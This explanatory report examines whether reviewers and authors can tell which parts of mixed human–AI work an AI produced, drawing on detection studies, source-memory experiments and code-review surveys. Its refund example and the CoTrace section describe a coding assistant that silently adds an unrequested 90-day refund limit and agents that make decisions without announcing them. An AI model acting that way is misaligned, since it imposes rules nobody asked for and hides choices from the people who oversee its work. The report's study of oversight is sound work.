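# Human oversight when reviewers cannot tell which parts of the work an AI did

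## What is hidden when people and AI share a piece of work?

Mixed work is a text, program or other product that a person and an AI both contributed to. Students write essays with chatbots, scientists use them to draft papers and peer reviews, lawyers prepare briefs with them, and programmers have coding assistants write whole functions. Much of this work goes to a reviewer, meaning anyone who must check it before an organisation accepts it, such as a fellow programmer, a journal's peer reviewer, an editor or a supervising lawyer. The reviewer usually receives a finished product under one person's name, with no reliable sign of which parts that person made. The work's provenance is how it was made, including which parts came from an AI.

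### A refund function

Programmers formally check each other's work through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program that others review before anyone merges it. The following example is invented, but each of its steps is ordinary.

A developer at an online shop has to add partial refunds for customers who send back some of the items in an order. She creates a new file, chooses the refund function's name and inputs, and writes the code that connects it to the returns page. A coding assistant writes the body of the function. She then asks the assistant for tests, which are small programs that run the function on sample orders and compare the results with the right answers. It writes six, and all pass.

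The developer reads the function over and notices that it ignores discounts. A customer who bought a 60-euro item with a 20 percent discount code paid 48 euros and would get 60 back. She changes two lines so that the function subtracts the discount, reruns the tests, sees them pass, and submits the pull request.

It still contains a mistake the developer made. Some of the shop's codes take off a fixed sum, but her two lines treat every code as a percentage. On a 200-euro order with 20 euros off, the 60-euro item really cost 54 euros, but the customer gets 48 back. No test catches this, because none of the assistant's sample orders has a discount. The function also refuses any refund more than 90 days after purchase. The developer never asked for a time limit, but she saw the line and left it in.

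The colleague who reviews the work has a short description, a green mark for the tests, and a diff, which lists the added and removed lines. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer in a similar position, who may be unable to tell from the record whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour or where the riskiest decisions were. In the refund change, the riskiest decisions are the two repaired lines and the 90-day limit, which look like every other line in the diff.

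### Whether, which parts, and in what role

The reviewer may not know whether the developer used AI, and people who try to judge from the work alone often do little better than chance. The developer can tell the reviewer through a disclosure, a statement that she used AI and sometimes how. Some coding tools do part of this automatically by adding a "Co-Authored-By" line with the tool's name to the message attached to a saved change.

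A reviewer can know that AI took part without knowing which parts it produced. "Written with an AI assistant" would be a true disclosure for the refund change, but it would cover the scaffolding, the function, the tests and the repair alike, although a person wrote two of the four. To tell them apart, the reviewer would need source labels, marks that attribute a part of the work to a person or to an AI. A source label is only a claim about provenance, and it may be wrong or missing. An "AI" label on the refund function would be wrong about two of its lines, the ones with the mistake. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey of 239 software practitioners, that reviewers rarely see provenance line by line and instead infer it from the description, the tests, the contributor's behaviour and signs that someone adapted the code by hand.

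Even a perfect line-by-line map would not show what role the AI played. An AI can supply the wording of a passage, its content, the idea behind it, or a judgment about what should be done. The 90-day limit is one line of code in the diff, but it is also a judgment about how the shop treats its customers. If the developer had retyped that line herself, an accurate record of who typed what would attribute it to her.

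Essays show the same thing more starkly. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) imagine two students. One works out an argument with a chatbot over twenty exchanges and types every word of the final text, but the chatbot proposed the central thesis and restructured key paragraphs. The other dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred exchanges and uses the chatbot as a typist. A record of who produced which words would credit the first essay to the student and the second to the chatbot, even though the first essay's thesis came from the chatbot and the second student thought the essay through. An instructor who has only the two essays cannot tell how either was written, and Kim and colleagues think that the students may not be able to either. Most real cases fall between these extremes. In 638 conversations that they analysed, the models accounted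 for 11 to 26 percent of the contributions that shaped the goals of the work.

### What people want the information for

People ask who did which part of the work for three reasons. They want to know where to look for errors, who is responsible for any that get through, and who earned the credit. Each reason calls for different information, so an answer that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

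A reviewer looking for errors in the refund change has perhaps half an hour. The most useful thing she could learn is that one assistant wrote both the function and its tests. Passing tests are then less reassuring than they seem, because the assistant may have overlooked the same problem in both. It would also help to know that somebody later changed two lines without adding a test for them. Both facts are about particular parts of the change and the order in which they were written. The overall proportion of AI-written lines would not help her. Nor would a rule to read the AI's lines most carefully, because it would draw her attention away from the developer's own mistake. Whether reviewers who know the source find more errors is a question that needs evidence.

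A person has to answer for an error, however much of the work an AI did. If refunds start going wrong, the shop needs someone who understood the function, chose to submit it and can fix it. The developer may fit that description for AI-written lines that she read closely, but fit it badly for a time limit that she skimmed past. Reviewers seem to be concerned when it is unclear who is responsible. Rahman and colleagues asked what would make respondents pause a review, and 29.3 percent named unclear ownership for pull requests by an AI, compared with 14.6 percent for pull requests by a person. They conclude that a reviewer needs to know who can back up the claims behind a generated change, as well as whether the code is correct.

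Credit depends mostly on the role each party played. An instructor who grades an essay for its argument needs to know who proposed the thesis, but that is recorded in the conversation history, which the student does not hand in. Credit can also be split even when responsibility is not, so the developer can be fully responsible for the refund function and deserve only part of the credit for it. A brief disclosure is therefore less informative than people may expect. An instructor who reads "I used an AI assistant" learns almost nothing about where the thesis came from, and a code reviewer who reads it learns nothing about the two repaired lines.

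### How much code AI writes

At the leading AI companies, most new code now comes from AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool Claude Code. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75 percent of that company's new code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the earlier figures as 50 percent the previous fall and 25 percent in 2024. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also in April, claimed a share for OpenAI's models similar to Anthropic's, counting code that the models co-authored.

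Some people no longer write any code themselves. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying he shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude.

Figures elsewhere are lower and less certain. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, which reports the survey, says the industry-wide share remains unmeasured. The 47 percent in Cross's (2026) *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* comes from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Surveys like these are only as accurate as developers' knowledge of which code was theirs, and "significantly assisted" can cover anything from a finished function to a suggestion that someone rewrote.

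Company records are better but also incomplete. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude and acknowledges gaps in the tracing. The remaining lines are not all human work, because other software generated some of them automatically. The company's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. So even the company that makes the model, with full access to its own systems, cannot sort all of its code into human and AI work, and an outside reviewer with a single diff has far less information.

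All of these are counts of code, and they leave out who decided what the code should do. Anthropic has published a separate measure of that, reported in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story from September 2026. The company says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, collaborates with people on more than 90 percent of it, and does none of the measured work fully autonomously. The two measures cover different months and different activities, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But an AI can evidently write four in five lines of a company's code while people still lead most of the research.

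### Why human review of this code matters

Pichai's 75 percent refers to code that Google's engineers approved. Such a figure is tolerable because a person is supposed to have reviewed the code before it takes effect. That review is especially important at an AI company, where the code includes the software that staff use to build and test the next models. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour at odds with what their makers intended, could compound as models build their successors. A reviewer who reads a change before it goes in is one of the people who can still stop this.

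The volume of code is straining this safeguard. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, since they measure quantity and not quality. But more lines still mean more for reviewers to read, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which many pull requests by AI agents in open repositories received no human review.

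One response is to have an AI do some of the reviewing. An automated Claude reviewer now examines proposed changes at Anthropic before they merge. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that such a reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Skilled engineers had written that code and missed those bugs, so the reviewer improves on human checking alone, though it would still have missed about two thirds. The finding also covers only mistakes made by people, so it doesn't establish whether Claude is as good at catching its own. When Claude is both author and checker, it may overlook the same things in both roles, which is also why the refund tests were weak.

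### Being AI-made and seeming AI-made

A reviewer who cannot see where a piece of work came from still forms a belief about its origin and acts on that belief. Rahman and colleagues use the term "perceived authorship" for a reviewer's belief that a pull request is mainly human or mainly AI, regardless of who or what wrote each line. They deliberately asked about perception, and did not assume that "human" pull requests were free of AI help or that "AI" ones were free of human work.

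Reviewers' beliefs about whether an AI did the work appear to matter a good deal. Of the respondents, 64.9 percent said they start with less trust in an AI's pull request than in a person's, and 61.1 percent said they demand more evidence before approving it. Faced with doubts they could not resolve, 43.9 percent would block an AI's pull request and 19.4 percent would block a person's. They also gave less weight to the author's track record, which reviewers ordinarily rely on. The respondents were describing their own habits and may act differently when busy. Still, their answers suggest that much of a reviewer's caution depends on a guess about whether an AI did the work.

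The reviewer's guess about who wrote the code doesn't change where the errors are, and it can be wrong in either direction. The refund change carries a familiar colleague's name, so the reviewer may assume she wrote all of it and trust the assistant's six tests as if they were hers. The reviewer may also suspect that code a programmer wrote entirely by hand came from an AI, because the style is tidy and the description is thorough.

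Research divides the same way. An experimenter who labels a text "AI" is studying belief, and can use a text that a person wrote. A researcher who wants to learn whether AI-written code contains more faults has to know which code an AI actually wrote. If reviewers reject more of the work labeled "AI", that doesn't mean the AI's work was worse.

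## Can readers and reviewers tell which parts an AI produced?

Most people do little better than chance when they try to tell whether a person or an AI wrote something. A few people who regularly work with AI writing do far better, at least with whole articles. Most of the experiments use items produced entirely by a person or entirely by an AI. A reviewer of mixed work has a harder task, because they have to find the AI's part within a single document.

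### How researchers measure the ability

In a typical experiment, people see a set of items, half made by people and half by an AI, and label each one "human" or "AI". Accuracy is the share of labels that are right. Someone who guesses at random will score about 50 percent, however often they guess "AI". For example, a reader who labels a random 70 percent of the items "AI" will correctly label about 70 percent of the AI items and 30 percent of the human ones, which averages out at 50. This is true only when the set is evenly split. If nine items in ten came from an AI, a reader could score 90 percent by labeling everything "AI".

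Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake people make, so researchers often report two other figures. The true positive rate is the share of AI-made items that a reader labels "AI". The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that the reader labels "AI". For the reader who guesses, both rates are 70 percent. A skilled reader has a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate, and the gap between the two measures skill.

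### Ordinary readers and professional reviewers

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Accuracy ranged from 28 percent, among 20 language instructors who judged translations into Arabic, to 100 percent, for two expert poets who both recognised an AI's poem. Both groups were very small, and most results were much closer to 50 percent.

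Text was the hardest material to judge. Only two of the 24 results on text were clearly above chance, meaning the whole 95 percent confidence interval lay above 50 percent. All three results on voices and three of the seven on images met that standard.

The count for text probably somewhat understates readers' ability. Ramos calculated the intervals from the number of people in each study rather than the number of judgments, so a small panel could hardly ever produce a clear result. Two raters of application statements for a physical therapy course were right 97 and 99 percent of the time, yet their study is not one of the two with clear results. But some of the large studies also found no ability. In one, 565 people judged whether social media accounts were bots and did about as well as chance.

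Experience in a field helps only a little. Twenty surgeons who read full-length manuscripts in their own specialty identified the author correctly 54 percent of the time, and 17 members of medical school admissions committees were correct 56 percent of the time on personal statements. Sixty-three university lecturers recognised 57 percent of AI-written thesis excerpts and 64 percent of human ones. They would therefore wrongly suspect 36 percent of students who wrote their own text.

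Participants in these experiments also have an advantage that reviewers may lack, because researchers ask them about AI directly. In one small study in the review, 21 women held written conversations and then judged whether their partner had been an AI. They were right 85 percent of the time when they knew beforehand that this was possible, and 52 percent when they did not. A reviewer checking whether a refund function works may never ask who wrote it.

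### People who often write with AI

The main exception is a study that Ramos's review does not include. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, took non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications. For each one, they had an AI write a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length, so that readers could not identify the AI articles by topic. They ran five experiments with 60 articles each, half human and half AI. Readers labelled every article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph. They received no training and never learned which answers were right.

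In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI articles. Four readers who either did not use AI or did not use it for writing caught 56.7 percent of the AI articles but also flagged about 52 percent of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. A fifth reader, who edited AI-generated text every day, classified the articles almost perfectly. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds to the fifth reader. On average, these five "experts" caught 92.7 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of the human ones.

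The same five people judged the articles in the other four experiments, which used different models or tried to disguise the AI's writing. The majority vote in the table is the label that at least three of the five chose.

| Source of the 30 AI articles | AI articles caught by majority vote | Individual true positive rates | Individual false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 87–97% | 0–7% |
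| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 80–100% | 0–30% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 30 | 87–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro | 29 | 17–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro, told to sound human | 30 | 0–100% | 0–23% |

The majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles, when it labeled an article by OpenAI's o1-pro as human-written. It never labeled a human-written article as AI-generated.

Paraphrasing, a common way to avoid detection, made almost no difference. The experts mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88 percent of their correct explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 69.8 percent for the unparaphrased GPT-4o articles. Perhaps another round of AI rewriting added more of the words that AI overuses. In the last experiment, Russell and colleagues compiled the experts' clues into a guidebook and instructed o1-pro to avoid them. The experts became less confident, but their majority vote was right about all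 60 articles.

Vocabulary was the most common clue, appearing in 53.1 percent of explanations. The experts knew which words AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed predictable sentence patterns (35.9 percent), grammar that was too perfect (24.8 percent), a lack of originality (23.7 percent) and quotations in which every speaker sounded the same (22.3 percent). The non-experts looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any unusual word as a sign of AI, and they expected people's grammar to be more correct than AI's, although it is less correct.

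One expert did much worse than the majority vote suggests. This reader caught at least 87 percent of the AI articles in each of the first three experiments, but only 17 percent of those by o1-pro and none when the model was told to sound human. The reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. A clue that works for one model can therefore be misleading for the next. All the models in the study date from 2024 and have since been replaced by much newer ones. The study shows that some people have this skill, but five people are too few to show how common it is among frequent users.

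Even a very good reader can make many false accusations when AI use is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 submissions are AI-written and that a reviewer has the experts' average error rates from the first experiment. The reviewer will flag about 93 of the AI-written submissions and about 30 of the 900 human ones, so about a quarter of the flagged authors will have written their own work. Having several experts vote could reduce such errors, but most reviewers work alone or in groups of two or three.

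### Whether feedback helps

If frequent users picked up their skill from experience, other people might be able to learn it too. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested this with 254 native Czech speakers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. Participants saw pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by GPT-4o and one by a person, and tried to pick the one by a person. Half, chosen at random, found out after each pair whether they were right, and the rest found out at the end.

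The group that got immediate feedback was right 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for the group that didn't. The feedback group also improved over only 17 pairs. Nobody told them what to look for, so they must have worked it out from their mistakes.

Participants tended to think that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, and feedback partly corrected this assumption. The odds of a right answer were nearly eight times as high when the human passage was in fact the more readable one, but only about three times as high among participants who received feedback. Feedback also made confidence a better guide to accuracy. Participants without feedback did worst when they were most confident, and were then right less than half the time. In the feedback group, the most confident answers were much more accurate.

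How often participants used AI made no significant difference. This result may differ from that of the study of frequent users because Milička and colleagues asked about AI use of every kind, whereas Russell and colleagues found skill at spotting AI text only in people who used AI for writing. Russell and colleagues' non-experts included people who used it for other things. The Czech passages were also much shorter than the American articles, so they gave readers fewer clues.

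Reviewers rarely get the kind of feedback that helped here. An editor who suspects that an AI wrote a paragraph usually doesn't find out whether it did. After years of reviewing, the editor could be very confident but no more accurate than at the start.

### Writers who expect a detector

Writers may also change what they do because they expect someone to check. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces about remote work, gave them all the same chatbot, and warned twelve of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and said which one they thought a human had written. The judges did not know that both writers had been given a chatbot.

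Judges picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54.13 percent of the time, in 1,999 comparisons. This figure does not measure accuracy, because most pairs had no right answer: writers in both groups had mostly pasted in the chatbot's text almost word for word. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that writer's two pieces as human 72 and 76 percent of the time. Without those two pieces, the difference between the groups shrinks by about half.

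So the judges seem to have been fairly good at recognising the writer who had worked alone. In the other pairs, they showed only a slight preference between two pieces that were mostly the chatbot's work. Tabach measured features such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and use of "I", and found no clear difference between the groups that would explain the preference. A judge who has to choose one piece as human will do so even if an AI wrote nearly all of both. Reviewers who compare submissions could likewise mistake the less obviously artificial one for human work.

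### Code

Ramos's review contains no studies of code. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, tested developers with three to five years of experience. Each saw 20 short functions, ten from open-source projects and ten written by ChatGPT. The 21 developers who judged Python code were right 50 percent of the time, and the 23 who judged Java were right 49.75 percent of the time.

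Across both languages, the developers mistook 58.86 percent of ChatGPT's functions for human work and 41.59 percent of the human functions for ChatGPT's. They therefore attributed about 41 percent of the AI's functions and about 42 percent of the human ones to ChatGPT. They leaned towards calling code human but could not tell the two apart.

When Xu and colleagues asked the developers for their reasons, they mostly mentioned coding style and the logic of the code, and a few said they followed their intuition. One said that ChatGPT's variable names were relatively long, while human developers preferred concise ones. These beliefs may be partly true, but they did not help the developers as a group.

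This result is dated, and developers' accuracy could since have changed in either direction. The functions came from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2023, and today's coding assistants can write whole programs. Developers have also had years to get used to AI-written code, as the expert readers had with AI-written prose. The test was also artificial. Xu and colleagues removed all comments from the code, and each function stood on its own. A reviewer of a pull request can read the comments and the description, and may know how the colleague who submitted it usually writes.

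### Finding the AI's part inside one document

In all of these experiments, people judged or compared whole items. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, used a game to test whether people could tell where an AI's contribution begins. The players, students on an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania, read ten-sentence passages one sentence at a time. A person always wrote the first sentence. An AI usually took over at some point and wrote the rest, but about a tenth of the passages were human throughout. After each sentence, players decided whether the AI had started yet.

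In more than 21,000 rounds, players found the exact point of the switch 23.4 percent of the time, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

In rounds with at least one AI sentence, players stopped on an AI-written sentence 72.3 percent of the time. The rules made this easy because the AI always wrote the rest of the passage after its first sentence, so a player who waited until the last sentence every time would have scored 100 percent on this measure. Some students discovered this, and Dugan and colleagues removed their answers. Players earned five points for stopping on the AI's first sentence, one point fewer for each sentence of delay, and nothing for stopping too early. Players averaged 2.08 points, compared with 1.31 for guessing.

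Players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5 even in rounds of the game where the passage changed halfway through to a completely different news article. Some of their errors must therefore have come from inattention, or from the difficulty of judging one sentence at a time, rather than from the quality of the AI's writing.

Players scored best when they suspected a sentence because of its content, saying that it went against common sense, was irrelevant or contradicted an earlier sentence. They scored worst when they relied on bad grammar. Recipes were easier to judge than news or stories, perhaps because players could check each step against the list of ingredients and notice, for example, a step that added cream when none was listed.

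Training helped here too. All players saw the right answer after every round, but those who earned course credit just for taking part did not improve, while those who received a detailed guide and earned credit according to their score did. Learning to find the switch seems to require instruction or a reason to try, as well as feedback.

Most of the AI sentences came from GPT-2, a 2019 model whose text often contradicted itself or drifted off topic. Newer models make such mistakes far less often, so the most reliable clues in the game are probably much weaker now.

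### Why skill with whole articles may not carry over

Real mixed work also switches between human and AI much more often than the passages in the game do. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded how 99 people wrote with and without an AI that could continue or revise their text. The texts averaged 459 words, about half of them the AI's, and switched between human and AI about 23 times, or roughly once a sentence. An older collection of co-written texts switches a little less often. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), the average stretch by a single author is three sentences or shorter in almost half of those texts.

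Identifying the AI's sentences is harder when the text can switch between authors any number of times, because there are more possible answers. A ten-sentence passage with at most one switch has ten possible answers. A 20-sentence text in which either author could have written each sentence has more than a million.

Short stretches also contain less evidence. For example, a telltale phrase might occur in one in ten AI sentences and one in a hundred human sentences, independently in each sentence. A reader who flagged every 40-sentence article containing the phrase at least twice would catch about 92 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flag about 6 percent of the human ones. The example is invented, but these two rates are close to the expert readers' real ones. A reader who used the same phrase to judge single sentences would catch only 10 percent of the AI ones. Some of the experts' other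 clues, such as quotations that all sound alike, cannot appear in a single sentence.

Mixed text has the advantage of showing readers the two styles side by side, where a sudden change of voice might stand out more than a consistent style would. Players in the boundary game could compare styles this way and still usually missed the exact switch, but they mostly read longer stretches by each author than a reader of a typical co-written text would.

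Editing can also remove the contrast. The experts still recognised AI text well after it was paraphrased, but an AI did the paraphrasing and left many of its usual words in place. A person revising an AI's draft may delete those words, add details from experience and make the sentences less regular. Russell and colleagues did not test such texts, so their experiments do not show whether the experts would recognise them. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* reports that editing by human experts makes AI text harder for detection software to recognise.

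For some passages, the right answer is unclear. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) raises the case of a person's text that an AI has lightly polished. Dycke and colleagues use a third label, "mixed", for cases such as words that a person wrote and an AI corrected. They also point out that a document can count as AI-written under one rule and human-written under another. One rule might depend on the share of AI words, and another on whether the AI supplied a key idea. Nobody can calculate a true positive rate for such documents without first choosing a rule.

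Readers can correctly judge whether an AI worded a text and still not know whose ideas it contains. For example, an expert could notice typical AI vocabulary in a paragraph that an AI polished but whose argument is entirely the author's own.

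## Do the people who used the AI know which parts were theirs?

A reviewer who can't tell which parts of a document came from an AI could ask the person who submitted it. The answer would depend on that person's source memory, their memory of where an idea or sentence came from. People often remember an idea well but misremember its source. In the main experiment on this question, people who had written up a chatbot's ideas in their own words claimed most of those ideas as their own a week later.

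### How people work out where an idea came from

The standard psychological account of source memory is the source monitoring framework, set out by Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay in *Source Monitoring* (1993). In this account, people infer where a memory came from by what it is like, because the memory has no tag recording its source. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and concludes that it was on the radio. Memories of things people saw or heard tend to contain more detail about sights, sounds and places, while memories of their own thoughts tend to contain more traces of mental effort. Someone who remembers struggling towards an idea will therefore usually conclude that it was their own.

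When a memory lacks such details, people rely on weaker cues. They may pick the source that seems most plausible, or assume an idea is their own because it comes to mind easily. Chatbots make these cues less reliable. A chatbot's suggestions fit the writer's topic, read smoothly and often end up in the same document as the writer's own sentences, so the two are hard to tell apart in memory. The writer also puts effort into choosing, correcting and extending the suggestions, and may later mistake that effort for the effort of having the idea.

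People mistook each other's ideas for their own long before chatbots existed. In one of two experiments in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012), 29 students took turns in small groups suggesting ways to improve their university and city. They then thought of three improvements to some of the ideas, pictured others, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they tried to write down only the ideas they had originally suggested themselves. On average, they included 1.59 of the other students' ideas that they had improved for their own use, but only 0.66 of those they had pictured and 0.62 of those they had left alone.

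The figure was also 1.59 for ideas that the students had improved on behalf of an older person, so the effect probably didn't occur because the improved ideas suited the students personally. Perfect and Stark think that improving an idea leaves the same mental traces as inventing one. In earlier experiments by the same group, the effect persisted even when participants could earn money by avoiding it.

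### The AI Memory Gap experiment

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember which work was theirs and which was a chatbot's. The 184 participants were adults in the United States and Britain, three quarters of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant received eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and entered five ideas of one to three words for each problem. They used a chatbot for half the problems and worked alone on the others. They then expanded each of their 40 ideas into a sentence, again using the chatbot for half.

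Each participant produced four kinds of item, because both the idea and the sentence could come from either the person or the AI. When participants used the chatbot, they had to paste in its text and could edit it only by deleting words. When they worked alone, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting. These restrictions gave the researchers a reliable record of the source of each idea and sentence.

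About a week later, participants saw 60 sentences, each with its problem. They had worked on 40 of them, and the other 20 were distractors they had never seen, included to detect people who claimed to recognise everything. For each sentence, participants said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how sure they were. Nobody had warned them of a memory test, and fewer than one in ten guessed that there would be one. Participants recognised 86.9 percent of the sentences they had worked on and correctly rejected 73.4 percent of the distractors.

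Overall, participants named the right source for 65.8 percent of their ideas and 72.8 percent of their sentences, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy varied greatly between the four kinds of item. The figures in the table are estimates from a statistical model, so they don't average exactly to these percentages.

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source |
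|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues also express these results as odds, which makes the differences sound larger. Compared with items that were entirely the person's own, the odds of correctly identifying an idea's source were 95 percent lower when the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, and 86 percent lower when the person supplied the idea and the AI wrote the sentence.

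Odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one. For items that were entirely the person's own, 92.4 percent of answers were right, so the odds were about 12 to 1. For AI ideas that people wrote up themselves, 37.7 percent were right, so the odds were about 0.6 to 1. The odds fell by 95 percent between the two, while accuracy fell by 55 percentage points. For people's own ideas that the AI wrote up, accuracy fell by 28 points.

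Participants who had written up one of the chatbot's ideas claimed it as their own about 62 percent of the time, so their accuracy, 37.7 percent, was still worse than guessing. The students who improved each other's ideas made a similar mistake.

The test's design may have added to the effect. Participants saw their sentences again but not their ideas, so someone who had forgotten where an idea came from could have assumed it had the same source as the sentence. Based on the sentence accuracies in the table, someone who always assumed this would be right about the idea's source about 90 percent of the time when the sources matched, and only about 20 percent of the time when they differed. Participants did better than that on mixed items, so they were not relying on this assumption alone. But it could explain why they did fairly well on items that came entirely from the AI, even if they didn't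 remember them well.

A further analysis estimated that participants remembered the source of only 39 percent of the ideas and 62 percent of the sentences they recognised, and guessed the rest. When they guessed, they tended to credit ideas to themselves and sentences to the AI. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that a bare idea feels like one's own thought, while a fluent sentence seems like something a chatbot would write.

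Participants may have remembered wording less well than their sentence scores suggest, because more than half said that style, such as tone or American spelling, could help them decide. Zindulka and colleagues reply that their participants were right far more often than people usually are when they try to recognise AI text. However, some frequent AI users recognise it well, and the participants in this study could also compare the chatbot's style with their own.

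### Confidence and accuracy

People's confidence gave little sign of these mistakes. On average, participants rated their confidence about an idea's source at 85 out of 100 when they had done everything themselves and at 80 when they had written up an AI's idea, even though they were usually wrong in the second case. For both kinds of mixed item, they were not significantly more confident about the source when they were right than when they were wrong. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an author who sounds sure about an idea's source is right.

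At the end, participants estimated how many items they had judged correctly. Relative to their true scores, their estimates were 12 percent too high for ideas and 6 percent too high for sentences, so a participant who was right about 60 percent of the ideas would typically have guessed 67 percent. This overconfidence is mild, but the scores cover all 60 items, including the distractors and the items that people had produced alone, so the item-by-item ratings are more informative about mixed work.

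### How far the result carries over

Some features of the task probably made remembering harder than it would be for real work. Participants produced 40 short items in a single session, were told when to switch between working alone and using the chatbot, and had no particular reason to care about the ideas. A scientist who spent months on a paper might well remember that a chatbot proposed its main hypothesis. Many real users can also look up their old conversations, which participants could not do.

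Other features of the experiment made attribution easier than it is in real work. Every idea and sentence had one recorded source, whereas real co-written text can switch between the person and the AI about once a sentence, and people often rewrite what the AI gives them. The experiment tested only a one-week delay, but authors may have to account for their AI use months later, for example when a journal introduces a disclosure rule after they have drafted a manuscript. It also did not include programming, so it is only indirect evidence about code.

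### Tracing who introduced each requirement

Long conversations raise a further difficulty, because an idea may develop over several messages from both sides. CoTrace, the software that Kim and colleagues used to analyse 638 conversations, tries to trace such ideas. Its basic unit is the requirement, a condition that the finished work either meets or doesn't, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan. It works in four steps:

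1. An AI model splits the conversation into single actions, such as asking a question or supplying code, and identifies what the two sides are trying to produce. It labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither.
2. The model lists the requirements for each product and records which actions created, changed or cancelled them.
3. The software finds earlier messages on a similar subject to each requirement. An AI judge then decides whether the actions in them influenced the requirement directly, indirectly or not at all, and scores the influence from 1 to 5.
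4. The software adds up the scores for each speaker and role.

The contribution of speaker *p* in role *k* to requirement *r* is

M(p, k, r) = sum of I(a → r) over all actions *a* that *p* performed in role *k*,

where I(a → r) is the influence score of action *a* on the requirement. The software then adds these totals across all the requirements for a product.

Suppose the developer of the refund function asks for "a sensible refund policy" and the assistant replies that refunds should expire after 90 days. The assistant gets 5 points for creating that requirement. If the judge gives the developer 2 points for the indirect influence of her vague request, and counts both actions as shaping the goal, the assistant has 5 of the 7 points, or 71 percent. It would keep those points even if the developer later typed the line herself.

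In the real conversations, the models did only 11 to 26 percent of the goal-shaping, but their share grew as the goals became more specific. They rarely set the overall aim, but they introduced 33 percent of the requirements in academic writing, 38 percent in planning and 47 percent in data analysis. A user may therefore remember correctly that the project was their idea without realising how many of the detailed decisions came from the AI.

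Vague instructions leave more of these decisions to the AI. Kim and colleagues simulated conversations between an AI assistant and another AI playing the user. The assistant introduced about 31 percent of the requirements in ordinary conversations, and about 70 percent when the other AI played a user who was unsure what they wanted.

The AI can also influence users indirectly, as when a user sees its draft and thinks of a requirement to add. The user states the requirement and will probably remember it as their own, which is partly true.

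CoTrace looks for requirements that someone states in the conversation, so it might miss unstated decisions, such as a 90-day limit that appeared only in the assistant's code. This could help explain why AI agents, which carry out tasks more independently than chatbots, introduced only 5 to 18 percent of the requirements in the same three kinds of task. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals, but the agents may also have made decisions without announcing them. In simulations, agents that had to send a message before each action introduced 43 percent of the requirements, compared with 25 percent for agents that could act silently.

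### What users thought after seeing the analysis

Kim and colleagues also asked ten students to use a chatbot to plan a day out for visiting parents. The students rated their own and the chatbot's contributions from 1 to 5, looked through CoTrace's analysis of their conversation, and rated them again.

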